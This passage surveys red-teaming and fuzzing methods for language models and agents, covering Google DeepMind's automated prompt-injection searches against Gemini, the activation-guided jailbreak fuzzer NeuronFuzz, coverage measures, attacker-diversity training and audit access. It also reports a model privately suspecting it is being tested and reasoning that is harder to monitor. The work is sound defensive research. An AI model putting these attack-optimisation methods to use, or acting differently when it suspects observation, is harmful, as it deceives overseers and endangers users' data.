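The last prompt is 20 times as likely to work as the first, but a tester who sees only replies would probably not notice. If the tester runs each of the five prompts ten times, there is a 72% chance that all 50 replies are refusals. If the scaffold always takes the most likely token, every run ends in a refusal. A tester who also sees the probabilities can rank all five prompts with one query each.

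A real tool call has many tokens, and its probability is the product of the tokens' probabilities. If the tester can supply the text of the call, the model can compute this product without generating a reply.

### Google DeepMind's attacks on Gemini

In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) compare searches with and without these probabilities. In their tests, a user asks Gemini to summarise an email or a calendar event, and the retrieved text contains an injection. The attack succeeds if Gemini calls a tool that sends the attacker private data from the conversation, such as a passport number. The same injection has to work across many conversations, so they score the best one from each search on 500 conversations that the search did not use.

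Google DeepMind built four automated attacks. In Actor-Critic, one model proposes an injection, the fuzzer reads the probability that Gemini will make the unwanted call, and a second model suggests improvements. Beam Search adds random tokens to a plain request and keeps those that raise that probability. The other two attacks use only Gemini's output. Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) scores each attempt by how many edits would turn the output into the unwanted call. Linear Generation rewrites successful injections into thousands of variants, and Google DeepMind used it mainly to produce training data.

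The table averages the published results for Gemini 2.0 Flash over 12 combinations of tool, data type and text format. The last two columns cover only passport numbers and are for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Google DeepMind had trained on such attacks.

| Attack | Feedback | Success on Gemini 2.0 | Median queries | Gemini 2.5, email | Gemini 2.5, calendar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TAP | Written output | 88% | 3,240 | 53.6% | 94.6% |
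| Beam Search | Probabilities | 71% | about 31,300 | 4.2% | 0% |
| Actor-Critic | Probabilities | 55% | 5,265 | 40.8% | 59.6% |

TAP did best in 10 of the 12 combinations on Gemini 2.0 and in both tests on Gemini 2.5. All three attacks were cheap, and Shi and colleagues put the cost of a highly successful injection against Gemini 2.0 Flash at under $10. They tested the models without the additional safeguards in Google's products, so the success rates don't measure how often such attacks would work against users of those products.

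The attacks differ in how they write text as well as in what they observe, so the table can't show how much access to probabilities helps on its own. For example, Beam Search's sharp drop in success on Gemini 2.5 may only mean that the new model had learned to ignore strings of random tokens. TAP is also less of a black-box method than its designers suggest, because it uses information that comes from an agent's trace. It compares the tool call Gemini wrote with the one the attacker wanted, and gives partial credit to a call with the right recipient but the wrong contents.

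### Why the probabilities were a poor guide

Actor-Critic scores an injection like this:

score = average log-probability of the unwanted call − average log-probability of a refusal

The averages are over tokens, because a plain sum would favour short texts. But an average can hide a single unlikely token that makes the whole call rare. Suppose the unwanted call has 20 tokens. For one prompt, the first token, which opens the tool call, has a probability of 0.1%, and each of the other 19 has a probability of 99% once the call has started. The model makes the call less than once in a thousand runs, yet the average log-probability corresponds to about 70% per token.

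With a second prompt, the model opens the call 20% of the time and then varies harmless details such as spacing and quotation marks, so each remaining token of the expected text has a probability of 60%. This attack works in about a fifth of runs, but its average score corresponds to a probability of 57% per token. If the refusal gets the same score with both prompts, the fuzzer will keep the first prompt, which almost never works.

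Shi and colleagues identify both flaws and report that none of the variations they tried made the search noticeably more efficient. One variation summed the log-probabilities, and another used only the least likely token in the call.

A separate experiment made random typographical changes to a weak injection for 100 steps, keeping whichever version succeeded most often. The injection's success rate on unseen conversations rose from 4% to 32%, but the measured probability of the unwanted call had little correlation with success, so a fuzzer guided by that probability would often have kept the wrong versions. The obvious scores failed, but a better one might work, such as one that adds up the probabilities of every acceptable wording.

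Defences can also make feedback less useful to a search without making the model safe. In eight of 24 combinations of attack and defence, searching against the defended model produced less successful attacks than searching against the undefended one, even though the first search could adapt to the defence. With one classifier as the defence, the best Actor-Critic injection developed on the undefended model succeeded 68.2% of the time, compared with 5.0% for the best one developed with the classifier on. Shi and colleagues suspect that such defences make the feedback too noisy or uneven to follow, so a tester should also try attacks that were not developed against the defended model.

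Reasoning models complicate the measurement further because the probability of a tool call depends on the reasoning before it, which varies between runs. A tester would have to average over several samples, which loses part of the saving.

Many testers can't get token probabilities, because some hosted reasoning models don't return them. An interface that returns only the few most likely tokens may also leave out a tool call with a probability of 0.1%. Shi and colleagues note that attackers can sometimes approximate the missing values indirectly, and cite research that did so by misusing a fine-tuning service for closed models.

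### NeuronFuzz: a score before the response

A fuzzer can use a model's activations to score a prompt without specifying the output in advance. NeuronFuzz reads them while the model processes the prompt and estimates how strongly the model has detected a harmful request. Xu and colleagues call it a white-box fuzzer. It looks for jailbreaks in models that answer a single message, not in agents.

To build the score, they recorded activations for 7,000 harmful prompts and 7,000 harmless ones. They added 1,000 pairs in which a harmful and a harmless request appear inside the same jailbreak template, so that a classifier couldn't succeed just by recognising the template. They then fitted a simple classifier 100 times, each time on a random 70% of the data. They kept the neurons (individual values within the activations) that were among the most informative in at least 60% of the fits and consistently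 pointed towards harm. A final classifier combines these neurons into an alarm score between 0 and 1:

alarm = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b))

Each z is a neuron's activation on a standard scale, each w is that neuron's weight in the classifier, and b is a constant. Building the classifier took less than 23 minutes per model on one GPU.

Plain harmful requests score close to 1 and harmless ones close to 0. A jailbreak template tends to lower the score of a harmful request, and the fuzzer prioritizes the templates that lower it most. If the model would refuse both a prompt that scores 0.95 and one that scores 0.70, the fuzzer keeps working on the second.

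To check whether attempts with lower scores succeed more often, Xu and colleagues sorted 4,000 jailbreak attempts on each of three models into ten groups by score. The success rate rose almost steadily as the score fell, with rank correlations between −0.93 and −0.98. They left out the two most resistant models because so few attempts had succeeded. On GPT-OSS-20B, only 14 attempts (0.35%) did. Those 14 had a much lower average score than the failures (0.63 against 0.96), but they are little evidence that the score works on resistant models, where it would help a fuzzer most.

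The main test gave each method 100 harmful questions and counted the share for which it found a working jailbreak.

| Model | NeuronFuzz | Best of four other methods |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 100% | 97% |
| DeepSeek-R1-14B | 100% | 94% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 76% | 49% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 96% | 48% |

NeuronFuzz's lead was large only on the two resistant models, where outcome feedback is sparse. It generated one full response per discovery, to confirm the result, while LLM-Fuzzer needed 180 to 304. The time saving was smaller, with NeuronFuzz taking 51 to 73 seconds per discovery, about half as long as LLM-Fuzzer. PAIR, a method in which a language model reads the responses and revises the prompt, took 43 to 59 seconds.

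Templates developed on two of the open-weight models also worked on other models without further changes. The best single template succeeded on an average of 44.1% of requests across six models that the team accessed through an API, with rates from 17.2% on Grok-4.5 to 85.2% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Ranking prompts and choosing edits

NeuronFuzz ranks prompts by their alarm scores, which requires only the activations. It also computes the score's gradient, which shows how sensitive the score is to each part of the prompt, and so where an edit is likely to matter. This requires the weights, because computing the gradient means working backwards through the whole network.

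An ablation on GPT-OSS-20B separates the two. All three versions had the same starting templates, the same mutation model and 100 rounds.

| Feedback | Where the fuzzer edits | Questions with a jailbreak |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Success or failure | Random places | 4% |
| Alarm score | Random places | 21% |
| Alarm score | Places chosen by gradient | 99% |

Ranking by activations added 17 percentage points and using gradients added another 78, so the headline results are mainly evidence for white-box testing. If a provider let trusted testers see an alarm score but kept its weights private, the testers could reproduce the version that reached 21% but not the one that reached 99%.

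That 21% may understate what ranking can do, because the mutator in this experiment was weak without gradients to guide it and only replaced a few tokens at random places. LLM-Fuzzer, which has a language model rewrite whole templates, reached 48% on the same model using only success or failure as feedback, although it had a different budget. The fairest test of activations as gray-box feedback would pair a mutator like LLM-Fuzzer's with the alarm score, but the ablation doesn't include that combination.

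The choice of neurons also mattered. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, random neurons gave a discovery rate of 16%, compared with 100% for the final set. Neurons that classify prompts well evidently don't always rank failed attacks well. Those chosen by an earlier statistical method separated plain harmful and harmless prompts nearly as well as the final set, but their discovery rate was 82% and their scores correlated less strongly with jailbreak success (−0.74 against −0.96).

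### Neuron coverage and its critics

NeuronFuzz favours prompts that move the score in one direction. A fuzzer could instead use activations as AFL uses code branches, and keep inputs that produce new activations. Researchers have tested image classifiers this way using neuron coverage, the share of neurons that at least one test input has pushed above a threshold.

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *RACC* that neuron coverage suits language models badly. Some versions need a profile of every neuron over the training data, which is impractical for a large model. More importantly, any change of subject activates different neurons, whether or not the change is relevant to safety.

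They propose to measure coverage along directions in the space of activations. They give the model 100 harmful prompts and find the 64 directions along which its activations vary most. A new prompt's position along direction v is

position = v · (h − μ),

where h is the prompt's activations and μ is the average for the original 100. In the simplest version of RACC, a direction counts as covered once some test prompt's position exceeds a threshold. If a set of tests covers 34 of the 64 directions, its coverage is 53%. Five other measures look at features such as pairs of directions that are active together. When the designers inspected a few of the directions, they found that one corresponded to violence and weapons, another to harassment and another to self-harm.

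They then added different kinds of prompts to a set of harmful ones and measured how much coverage rose. The figures are averages over three models (Vicuna-7B, Llama-2-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B), given first for the SorryBench collection and then for ORBench.

| Prompts added | Average of five neuron-level measures | Average of six RACC measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reworded copies | +7.8% / +21.7% | +1.7% / +6.7% |
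| Harmless prompts | +21.6% / +43.3% | +0.8% / +2.7% |
| Successful jailbreaks | +9.6% / +12.9% | +7.7% / +17.9% |

Harmless prompts improved the tests' neuron-level scores far more than working jailbreaks did. The basic form of neuron coverage was also limited because it started at 99% or more and could hardly rise, as with FLARE's list of expected behaviours.

The difference also affected which tests the measures selected. Wei and colleagues mixed useful prompts with an equal number of harmless or reworded ones and took the half that each measure ranked highest. On SorryBench, neuron-level coverage retrieved 25% of the useful prompts, compared with about 50% expected from random selection. The RACC measures retrieved 66% to 75%.

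RACC can saturate too. On Qwen-2.5-7B, the starting prompts already covered 99% to 100% of the directions and nearly all the pairs. A threshold that suits one model may therefore be useless on another, although the designers offer a way to set it automatically. They used RACC only to choose among existing prompts, so its ability to guide a fuzzer's mutations is untested. The largest model they tested had 13 billion parameters.

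The directions seem to reflect a prompt's subject matter at least as much as its intent. They come only from harmful prompts, so they describe how such prompts differ from one another. In one case study, a harmless question about how the model protects user data from hackers activated the most pairs.

### From harmful requests to misled agents

NeuronFuzz and RACC look for activity associated with harmful requests, but an injection may contain nothing harmful. "Forward the latest invoice to this address" is an attack when it comes from a stranger's email, even though it would be an ordinary instruction from the user. Shi and colleagues argue that safety training has the same limitation, since even a perfectly safe model could follow an injected instruction because it looks legitimate.

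The alarm score would probably work poorly in such cases. NeuronFuzz searches for wordings that lower the alarm score, but an innocent-looking instruction may not raise it at all. Harmless prompts averaged 0.001 on four of the five models. If most injections score about that low, whether or not the agent obeys them, the fuzzer has almost nothing to rank them by. RACC would have a similar problem, since it is designed to give no credit for harmless inputs.

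The score might still help with injections that ask for something plainly harmful, such as stealing login keys. Even there, it would measure whether the model recognised the harm, not whether the model thought the user had asked for the action. An agent can fail solely by misjudging what the user asked for, as GPT-5.1 did when it decided that planted payment details belonged in a sports camp's agenda.

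NeuronFuzz's method may be easier to transfer to agents than its score. A tester could build a classifier from pairs in which the same instruction appears once in the user's message and once in a retrieved document. As in NeuronFuzz's paired templates, only the property of interest would differ. The resulting score could estimate how far the model treats an injection as coming from the user, which is closer to what a fuzzer for agents needs to measure.

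Some evidence suggests that models contain such a signal. Shi and colleagues tested a detector called Attention Tracker on Gemma-2-9B, a small open-weight model. The detector uses the model's internal attention weights, which determine how much each earlier token influences the next one, to check whether an injection has drawn attention away from the original instruction. At a setting that wrongly flagged 10% of ordinary emails, it caught 87% of Beam Search attacks and 69% of Actor-Critic attacks.

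A fuzzer can tolerate a 10% error rate in a feedback signal, though it would be a nuisance in a product that blocks emails. The lower detection rate on Actor-Critic is more of a concern, because those attacks use natural language, as an innocent-looking injection would. Beam Search's random tokens may disturb attention in ways that are easier to spot. The experiment also measured only detection, so it doesn't show whether smaller shifts in attention would help to rank failed injections.

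Shi and colleagues speculate that a model may keep something like an "instruction pointer", the part of a processor that tracks which instruction to run next. If researchers could find one, a fuzzer could check directly whether a mutation had moved it towards the injected text.

### Turning activations into text

Tools that translate activations into text could show a tester something nobody thought to measure, whereas a classifier measures only the property its designers chose. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one such tool from Anthropic. Its two parts both start as copies of the model under study. The first turns an activation into a written description, and the second tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is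 close to the original, so the description has to carry information about the activation.

The tool could reveal when an agent resists an injection only because it suspects a test, even if that suspicion doesn't appear in its reasoning trace. Anthropic used the tool on Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found such unspoken suspicion. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, the tool's descriptions indicated awareness of a test in more than 5% of cases in 10 of 16 evaluations, while the model almost never stated this awareness in most of them.

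The descriptions may be wrong, however. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't explicitly reward faithful or easily interpreted explanations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative over training on three Claude models, and they checked their case studies with independent methods. A fuzzer would have to act on thousands of descriptions without such checks. It would also have to run a second language model for every activation it read, which could cancel out the compute saved by not generating responses.

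The Jacobian lens, which lists concepts that a model represents in its middle layers, takes less compute. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report an improved version that more reliably finds the intermediate ideas a model uses in its reasoning. It applies a single matrix at each layer, so a fuzzer could run it on every mutant. They describe the work as preliminary, and a list of concepts leaves more to interpret than a sentence does. If "email" and "stranger" both appear, the agent may be about to email a stranger or about to refuse.

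Interest in these tools is growing partly because models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. He thinks this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations.

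Like reasoning traces, even unreliable descriptions could help a fuzzer if they helped it rank failed prompts better than chance. Testing this would take an ablation like the one on GPT-OSS-20B, but with an agent as the target and only the descriptions varying. Anthropic has released its code and trained versions for popular open-weight models, so researchers outside the company could run the ablation.

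## What makes a feedback signal useful

The fuzzers described so far differ in what they observe, what they treat as progress and how much access they need.

| System | What it observes | What counts as progress | Access it needs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AgentVigil | Whether the attack succeeded | Success on more tasks, with a bonus for new ones | A place to put text, and a way to check the result |
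| VeriGrey | Tool calls | A new tool, transition or sequence | The scaffold, to wrap its tools |
| AgentFuzz | Methods that ran | Getting closer to a sink | The scaffold's source code |
| ChainFuzzer | Tool calls and reasoning text | Following more of a planned chain | The tools' source code and full traces |
| FLARE | Messages and tool calls | A listed behaviour or speaking order not yet seen | Source code, settings and logs |
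| U-Fuzz | The ranked list of retrieved memories | A new list, or a shift after rewording | The retrieval record and control of the memory |
| OpenAI's Atlas attacker | Reasoning and actions | Whatever the attacking model judges promising | A simulator and raw reasoning |
| Google DeepMind's Actor-Critic | Token probabilities | The unwanted call gains on a refusal | An interface that returns probabilities |
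| NeuronFuzz | Activations and gradients | A lower alarm score | The model's weights |

A useful feedback signal has to distinguish runs that differ in relevant ways, stand out from random variation, be related to failure and help find more than one kind of weakness. Google DeepMind's tests with token probabilities showed that more access doesn't guarantee a better signal.

### Granularity

A fuzzer checks whether a run did anything new by reducing its trace to a label and comparing that label with earlier ones. Suppose a user asks an office assistant to email a summary of the day's messages to a colleague, Ana, and the fuzzer tries three injections in order. The last three columns show whether it would treat each run as new under three ways of labelling tool calls.

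| Run | What the agent did | Tool names only | Names and full arguments | Names and type of recipient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Listed the emails, then sent Ana "Here is today's summary" | New | New | New |
| 2 | Listed the emails, then sent Ana "Today's summary is below" | Seen before | New | Seen before |
| 3 | Listed the emails, then sent a stranger "Here is today's summary" | Seen before | New | New |

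If the fuzzer records only tool names, it discards run 3, in which the agent sent private information to a stranger. Recording full arguments makes it keep run 2, even though the agent only worded its message differently. If it records whether the recipient is a colleague or a stranger, it keeps run 3 and discards run 2.

A label like this requires the tester to know which arguments matter. For an email tool it is probably the recipient, for a file tool the folder, and for a shell tool the program the command starts. Any such choice misses some changes in behavior. For example, if an injection made the agent send Ana false figures, the label in the last column wouldn't change. One compromise is to use a coarse label to decide which prompts to keep and a finer one only to rank them.

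There is a statistical way to check whether a label is too fine or too coarse. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, a framework for testing agents released in March 2026, estimates how many distinct paths an agent could take with a formula that ecologists use to estimate how many species live in an area:

estimated paths = paths seen + (paths seen once)² / (2 × paths seen twice)

If 100 runs of one agent are labelled by tool names, they might show 12 distinct paths, of which 2 appeared once and 2 appeared twice. The estimated total is 12 + 4/4 = 13 paths, so the tests have already covered 92% of the paths this label can distinguish, and the signal will soon stop showing new ones, as FLARE's did. Labelled with full arguments, the same runs might show 96 paths, of which 93 appeared once and 2 appeared twice. The estimated total is then about 2,260 and coverage is 4%, so the fuzzer will treat nearly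 every run as new. A good label falls between these two, with many repeated paths and an occasional new one.

Bhardwaj uses the formula to measure coverage, not to choose labels. The formula assumes that runs are independent, but a fuzzer derives each prompt from an earlier one, so the result is only a rough guide.

### Noise

Because a language model's choice of tokens is usually partly random, an agent can behave differently on identical inputs. Suppose an agent opens the user's calendar in 5% of runs for reasons unrelated to any injection. A fuzzer that hasn't yet seen this path makes ten mutations, none of which has any effect. The chance that at least one of them appears to have discovered something is

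1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%.

Most agents probably have several rare paths. If an agent has five, each taken in a separate 5% of runs, the chance that at least one of ten runs takes a rare path is 1 − 0.75¹⁰ = 94%.

The immediate problem is that the fuzzer wastes mutations on a prompt that had no effect. A second problem can appear later, as with FLARE's misread logs. Once the fuzzer has recorded the calendar path by chance, a rule that rewards only unseen paths will discard a later mutation that actually makes the agent open the calendar in half of its runs. Counting how often each prompt leads to a path would avoid this, but it requires repeated runs.

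The fuzzer can use fewer runs by repeating only the prompts that look promising. Suppose it reruns each of these three times and keeps it if the new path reappears at least once. A path that occurs by chance in 5% of runs has a 14% chance of reappearing, while one that the mutation causes in half of runs has an 88% chance. The check removes most false discoveries and keeps most real ones. If a quarter of prompts look promising, each prompt takes 1.75 runs on average, so 100 runs cover about 57 prompts. ChainFuzzer's rule of five successes in a row is stricter, but it applies to finished prompts, not near misses.

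A tester could also record the agent's ordinary behaviour before fuzzing begins. Rare paths take many runs to record. If the agent follows a path in 5% of runs, the tester needs 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Bhardwaj points out that coverage analysis can use traces that a company has already stored, without extra model calls. The same traces could show which paths are normal, at least for tasks that users request often.

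AgentAssay addresses the related problem of deciding whether an agent has got worse after a change to its prompt, tools or model. It returns a verdict of pass, fail or inconclusive. For example, if an agent must succeed at least 85% of the time and succeeds in 45 of 50 runs, the 95% confidence interval is about 79% to 96%, which includes the 85% threshold, so the verdict is inconclusive. At the same success rate, about 200 runs would be enough for a pass.

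Comparing versions is expensive too. By Bhardwaj's formula, detecting a 10-percentage-point drop in success rate takes about 100 runs per scenario if the agent normally succeeds 95% of the time, and about 190 if it normally succeeds 90%. Bhardwaj puts a complex run on a leading model at $5 to $15, so 100 runs of each of 50 scenarios would cost $25,000 to $75,000.

Stopping a test as soon as the evidence is strong enough saves many runs. In experiments with four models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, AgentAssay's early-stopping rule needed 22 runs where a fixed test used 100. The agents succeeded in every run, which is the easiest possible case. For an agent that succeeds exactly 90% of the time, with 90% as the threshold, the expected number is over 50. A fuzzer could use the same rule to stop repeating a prompt once the result is clear.

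AgentAssay also turns each trace into 14 numbers, including measures of tool use, length, errors and cost, and compares groups of runs while allowing for normal variation in those numbers. This would suit a fuzzer, because a prompt that shifts the agent's behaviour well beyond its usual range is more promising than one that produced an odd sequence once.

However, the evidence for it is weak. Bhardwaj reports that the method detected behavioural changes 86% of the time, compared with 0% for pass-or-fail tests. But success rates never changed in these experiments, so the pass-or-fail tests had nothing to detect. Bhardwaj also didn't deliberately introduce any changes, which makes it hard to tell real detections from false alarms.

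### Coverage and failures

A signal can be finely tuned and repeatable and still have little to do with failure. Researchers have studied this question longest in ordinary fuzzers. *On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking* (Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman, 2022) found a very strong correlation between how much code a fuzzer covers and how many bugs it finds. But the rankings of fuzzers by coverage and by bugs found didn't agree well, and the fuzzer with the best coverage wasn't always the best at finding bugs. These results are compatible because no fuzzer can find a bug in code it never runs, but among fuzzers that reach much the same code, the inputs they try there probably matter more.

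Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, found a similar gap in agents. In October 2026 they examined the tests developers had written for ten open-source agents, including OpenClaw, Aider and OpenHands. They focused on scaffold code that depends on the model's output, such as the part that reads a tool call and decides what to run. This code made up 22% of the lines but 32% of the branches. The tests ran 44% of its lines on average, from 5% in RD-Agent to 93% in Kimi Code.

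The tests never reached 49.86% of a sample of 700 conditions in this code, and they tried every outcome of only about a quarter. Conditions that control how agents coordinate were the least tested, with 63% never reached, probably because reaching them requires recreating a long history of earlier steps.

Xiong and colleagues then planted small faults in the same code. On average, 38% of the faults were in places that no test reached, which is a good argument for coverage. But the tests missed another 26% even though they ran the faulty code. That is more than four in ten of the faults they executed.

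A bug in Browser Use, an agent that operates web browsers, shows how a test can run faulty code without exposing the fault. The program removes passwords and other secrets before it saves a history of the agent's actions. Its code checked text inside a list but did not check a list inside another list, so a secret stored there stayed in the saved file. A test that put an ordinary number in the list would have run the same code without revealing the bug. The test that exposed it put a made-up secret in the inner list and then read the saved file.

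Even knowing where a bug is may not be enough to expose it. Xiong and colleagues gave test generators the locations of 250 past bugs. The best general-purpose generators, running on GPT-5-mini, found 2. Their own generator, built to respect the data formats and prior steps that each part of a scaffold expects, found 43, but only 15 when it lacked support for those requirements.

These results suggest that branch coverage would be more useful for agents if it counted only branches that depend on the model's output. This would exclude much of the code that runs the same way whatever the model does, but it would still miss harmful decisions carried out through correct code.

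In May 2026, Kahani and Bagherzadeh proposed criteria closer to those decisions. They treat a multi-agent system as a map of agents, tools and permissions. A complete set of tests should reach every agent, make every permitted tool call, trigger every handover between agents and challenge every restriction on tool use. A test doesn't challenge a restriction just because the agent made no forbidden call, since the agent may never have had a reason to try one.

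The evaluation covered ten systems, each tested once with GPT-4.1 mini and up to five attempts per item. The detailed results add up to 45 of 65 permitted tool calls and 31 of 41 handovers, although the abstract gives 54 of 75 and 36 of 48. The tests made all the permitted calls in four systems where every tool was at most one handover from the starting agent. More than half of the 20 missed calls came from one system, where many of the listed tools were handovers that the test software couldn't call. A fuzzer guided by such a list would waste attempts on items that no prompt can reach.

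The restrictions relate most directly to failure, since breaking one is something the developer wanted to prevent. Adversarial requests led agents in six of the ten systems to attempt 23 of the 248 forbidden calls. But the 248 are all the combinations of agent and tool that the developers hadn't permitted, and the test software supplied dummy tools to record the attempts. In the original programs, an agent may not have had the tool at all, in which case the attempt couldn't have done any harm.

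Kahani and Bagherzadeh say that full coverage doesn't guarantee safety or good answers. In one of their tests, a tool returned garbled data and the agent sometimes made up a plausible reply from it. The test passed because it checked only that the agent called the tool, gave a substantial answer without crashing and didn't show the user the raw error. Bhardwaj asserts that tests with higher coverage of an agent's tools, paths and states find more faults, but didn't count faults in the AgentAssay experiments.

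### Diversity

A signal that leads to many failures may keep leading to the same one. This matters most when developers train an agent on the attacks a search has found. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) studied the problem by comparing two attacking models trained with reinforcement learning, one introduced in *PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, March 2026) and an earlier one called RL-Hammer.

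PISmith and RL-Hammer both attacked Qwen3-4B on 560 pairs of user and injection tasks. PISmith succeeded on 69% of the pairs and collected 7,132 working injections, compared with 33% and 4,282 for RL-Hammer. He et al. then trained the model to resist each collection and tested the resulting models on 40 AgentDojo pairs with three attacks that weren't used in training. They did the same with Llama-3.1-8B, and trained each model in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by imitation of its own behaviour when no injection was present. The table gives the success rate of the most effective of the three attacks, so lower is better. The last column is for PIPETTE, their own attacker.

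| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's injections | Trained on PISmith's | Trained on PIPETTE's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

PISmith's larger collection produced the weaker defence in three of the four setups. He et al. attribute this partly to repetition. Once an attacking model finds a technique that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, it can earn its reward by rewording that technique for thousands of tasks. Both attackers had incentives for variety, but the incentives measured differences in text. The RL-Hammer paper reports that its attacker could satisfy such an incentive by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant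 words.

PIPETTE rewards new techniques instead:

1. A language model reads each successful injection and describes how it redirects the agent, leaving out details such as account numbers.
2. The system converts the descriptions into lists of numbers and finds a small set of basic techniques that can be combined to reproduce them.
3. For each new injection, another model rates from 1 to 5 how fully the known techniques explain it. The system rescales the rating to run from 0 to 1.
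4. The attacker earns a bonus of

   bonus = success × (1 − explained share)

   where success is 1 or 0. A working injection rated 5 earns nothing extra, and one rated 2 earns 0.75. A failed injection earns no bonus however original it is, so the attacker can't profit from writing nonsense.
5. The system rebuilds the set of techniques at regular intervals, so a new technique stops earning a bonus once it has become familiar.

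By this measure, the techniques in RL-Hammer's collection explained only about 20% of a set of unseen attacks on Qwen3-4B, and further training barely raised that share. PISmith's collection also stopped improving early. PIPETTE's collection reached about 60%.

The case for diversity is plausible but unproven. Three of the four comparisons between PISmith and RL-Hammer differ by only one or two tasks out of 40, and the fourth is 19 tasks against 11. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* notes that the team chose those 40 because simple attacks had already worked on them, so they represent known weak spots rather than typical use. PIPETTE's collection was also the largest for both models, with 8,299 injections for Qwen3-4B, so its success could come from size, variety or both. Training on equal-sized samples from each collection would help separate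 these effects. He and colleagues don't claim that narrow coverage is the only cause, and they haven't checked the model's novelty ratings against human judgment.

The complete system also rewards the defending agent during training for checking whether each action serves the user's request. With that training, attackers allowed about 250 attempts succeeded on at most 10% of the 40 task pairs across three models. On GPT-OSS-20B, the stronger attack's success rate fell from 92.5% to 10%.

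A fuzzer that tracks tool calls is less likely to count a reworded prompt as new, because the agent has to act differently first. But the number of different behaviours is a poor measure of how many techniques the fuzzer has found. One technique can produce dozens of different tool sequences, and if two unrelated techniques both get an agent to open the calendar and do nothing else, VeriGrey keeps the first prompt it tries and discards the other.

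### Choosing a signal for the job

If the agent fails fairly often, success counts may be enough for a tester who wants to find any failure, and collecting them requires no access to traces. Otherwise, the tester can reward near misses and new tool calls, with the calls labelled at a moderate level of detail. Reasoning text can add clues about why an attempt failed, as long as the search doesn't depend on that text being faithful.

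Choosing some seeds at random is also worthwhile, because it lets the tester check whether the signal helps on this particular agent. If mutants of random seeds succeed 5% of the time and mutants of seeds chosen using the signal succeed 10% of the time, the tester needs about 430 mutants in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A campaign of 100 runs is too small for this, so the tester would have to combine results from many campaigns.

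To reach a known danger, a tester needs a signal that measures how close each run gets to it, because a run can be new without being any closer. A tester who has the source code can measure distance to the sink, preferably with separate scores for tool and argument, as in VIPER-MCP. Otherwise, the tester can list the steps the harmful action requires and count how many appear in the trace. If the danger is a forbidden tool call, Kahani and Bagherzadeh's method can list the targets automatically, but someone should remove those that the real program makes impossible before using them.

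A varied test set needs a signal that keeps guiding the search after the first successful attack. *SIRAJ*, a framework for testing agents, uses the agent's definition to generate starting cases that differ in potential harm, tools involved and source of risk, then refines its attacks using traces of earlier attempts. Its method of generating starting cases covered 2 to 2.5 times as many harmful outcomes and tool-call paths. A tester could combine this with PIPETTE's approach by sorting successful attacks by both technique and outcome, and generating more tests for combinations with few examples. Before using the set for training, the tester should hold back a few whole techniques. If the trained agent resists new wordings of the attacks it has seen but fails on the held-back techniques, the set was too narrow.

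## Gray-box testing compared with black-box and white-box testing

A company that tests its own agent usually has the logs it needs for gray-box testing, and reading them adds fairly little to the cost of a run. Gray-box testing is therefore a sensible default for such a company, although no published study seems to compare all three kinds of testing on the same agent with the same budget. Outside testers often have to rely on black-box testing. White-box testing mainly suits people who build models or use downloadable ones.

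### The best case for each

Black-box testing requires only a way to get text to the agent and check what happened. A bank choosing between two suppliers' agents can run the same tests on both, even if one supplier keeps its logs private. The tests also cover the whole product, including any filters around the model. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that black-box results are faithful to how a system would behave in practice. Testers who use activation scores still have to check that a promising score leads to a real failure. Black-box testers also see roughly what most attackers see, so the effort they need is a rough guide to how much an attacker would need.

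Gray-box testing works for companies that pay for access to another company's model, and they can keep using the same fuzzer if they switch models. After the search ends, the trace can also help explain why an attack failed, by showing whether a filter removed the injected text or the model read it and refused. A developer who sees only the harmless final answer might credit the model and turn off the filter that blocked the attack.

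White-box testing provides the densest signal. A model computes thousands of activations for each token, and gradients show which parts of a prompt to change. Most of NeuronFuzz's improvement came from using these gradients.

White-box methods are hard to apply to agents. *PQR* (2026), which presents a framework for generating realistic questions that make agents fail, describes these methods as unsuitable for agents that are mainly accessible through an API. Even testers who have the weights can compute gradients only through the network, not through the web searches and file edits that are also part of an agent's run. Gradients therefore give them precise guidance about the model's next step but much less about a failure ten steps later.

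### Is black-box access enough for an audit?

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that outside auditors need more than a model's outputs. As far as was publicly known at the time, auditors of leading models had received little beyond those outputs.

A black-box audit can't test every possible input, so its results depend on which questions the auditor thinks of. A developer who knows the tests can correct those particular answers without fixing the underlying flaw. Black-box auditors also can't study a system's parts separately, for example by testing an input filter apart from the model. A weak audit can do harm if it makes people trust a system more than they should.

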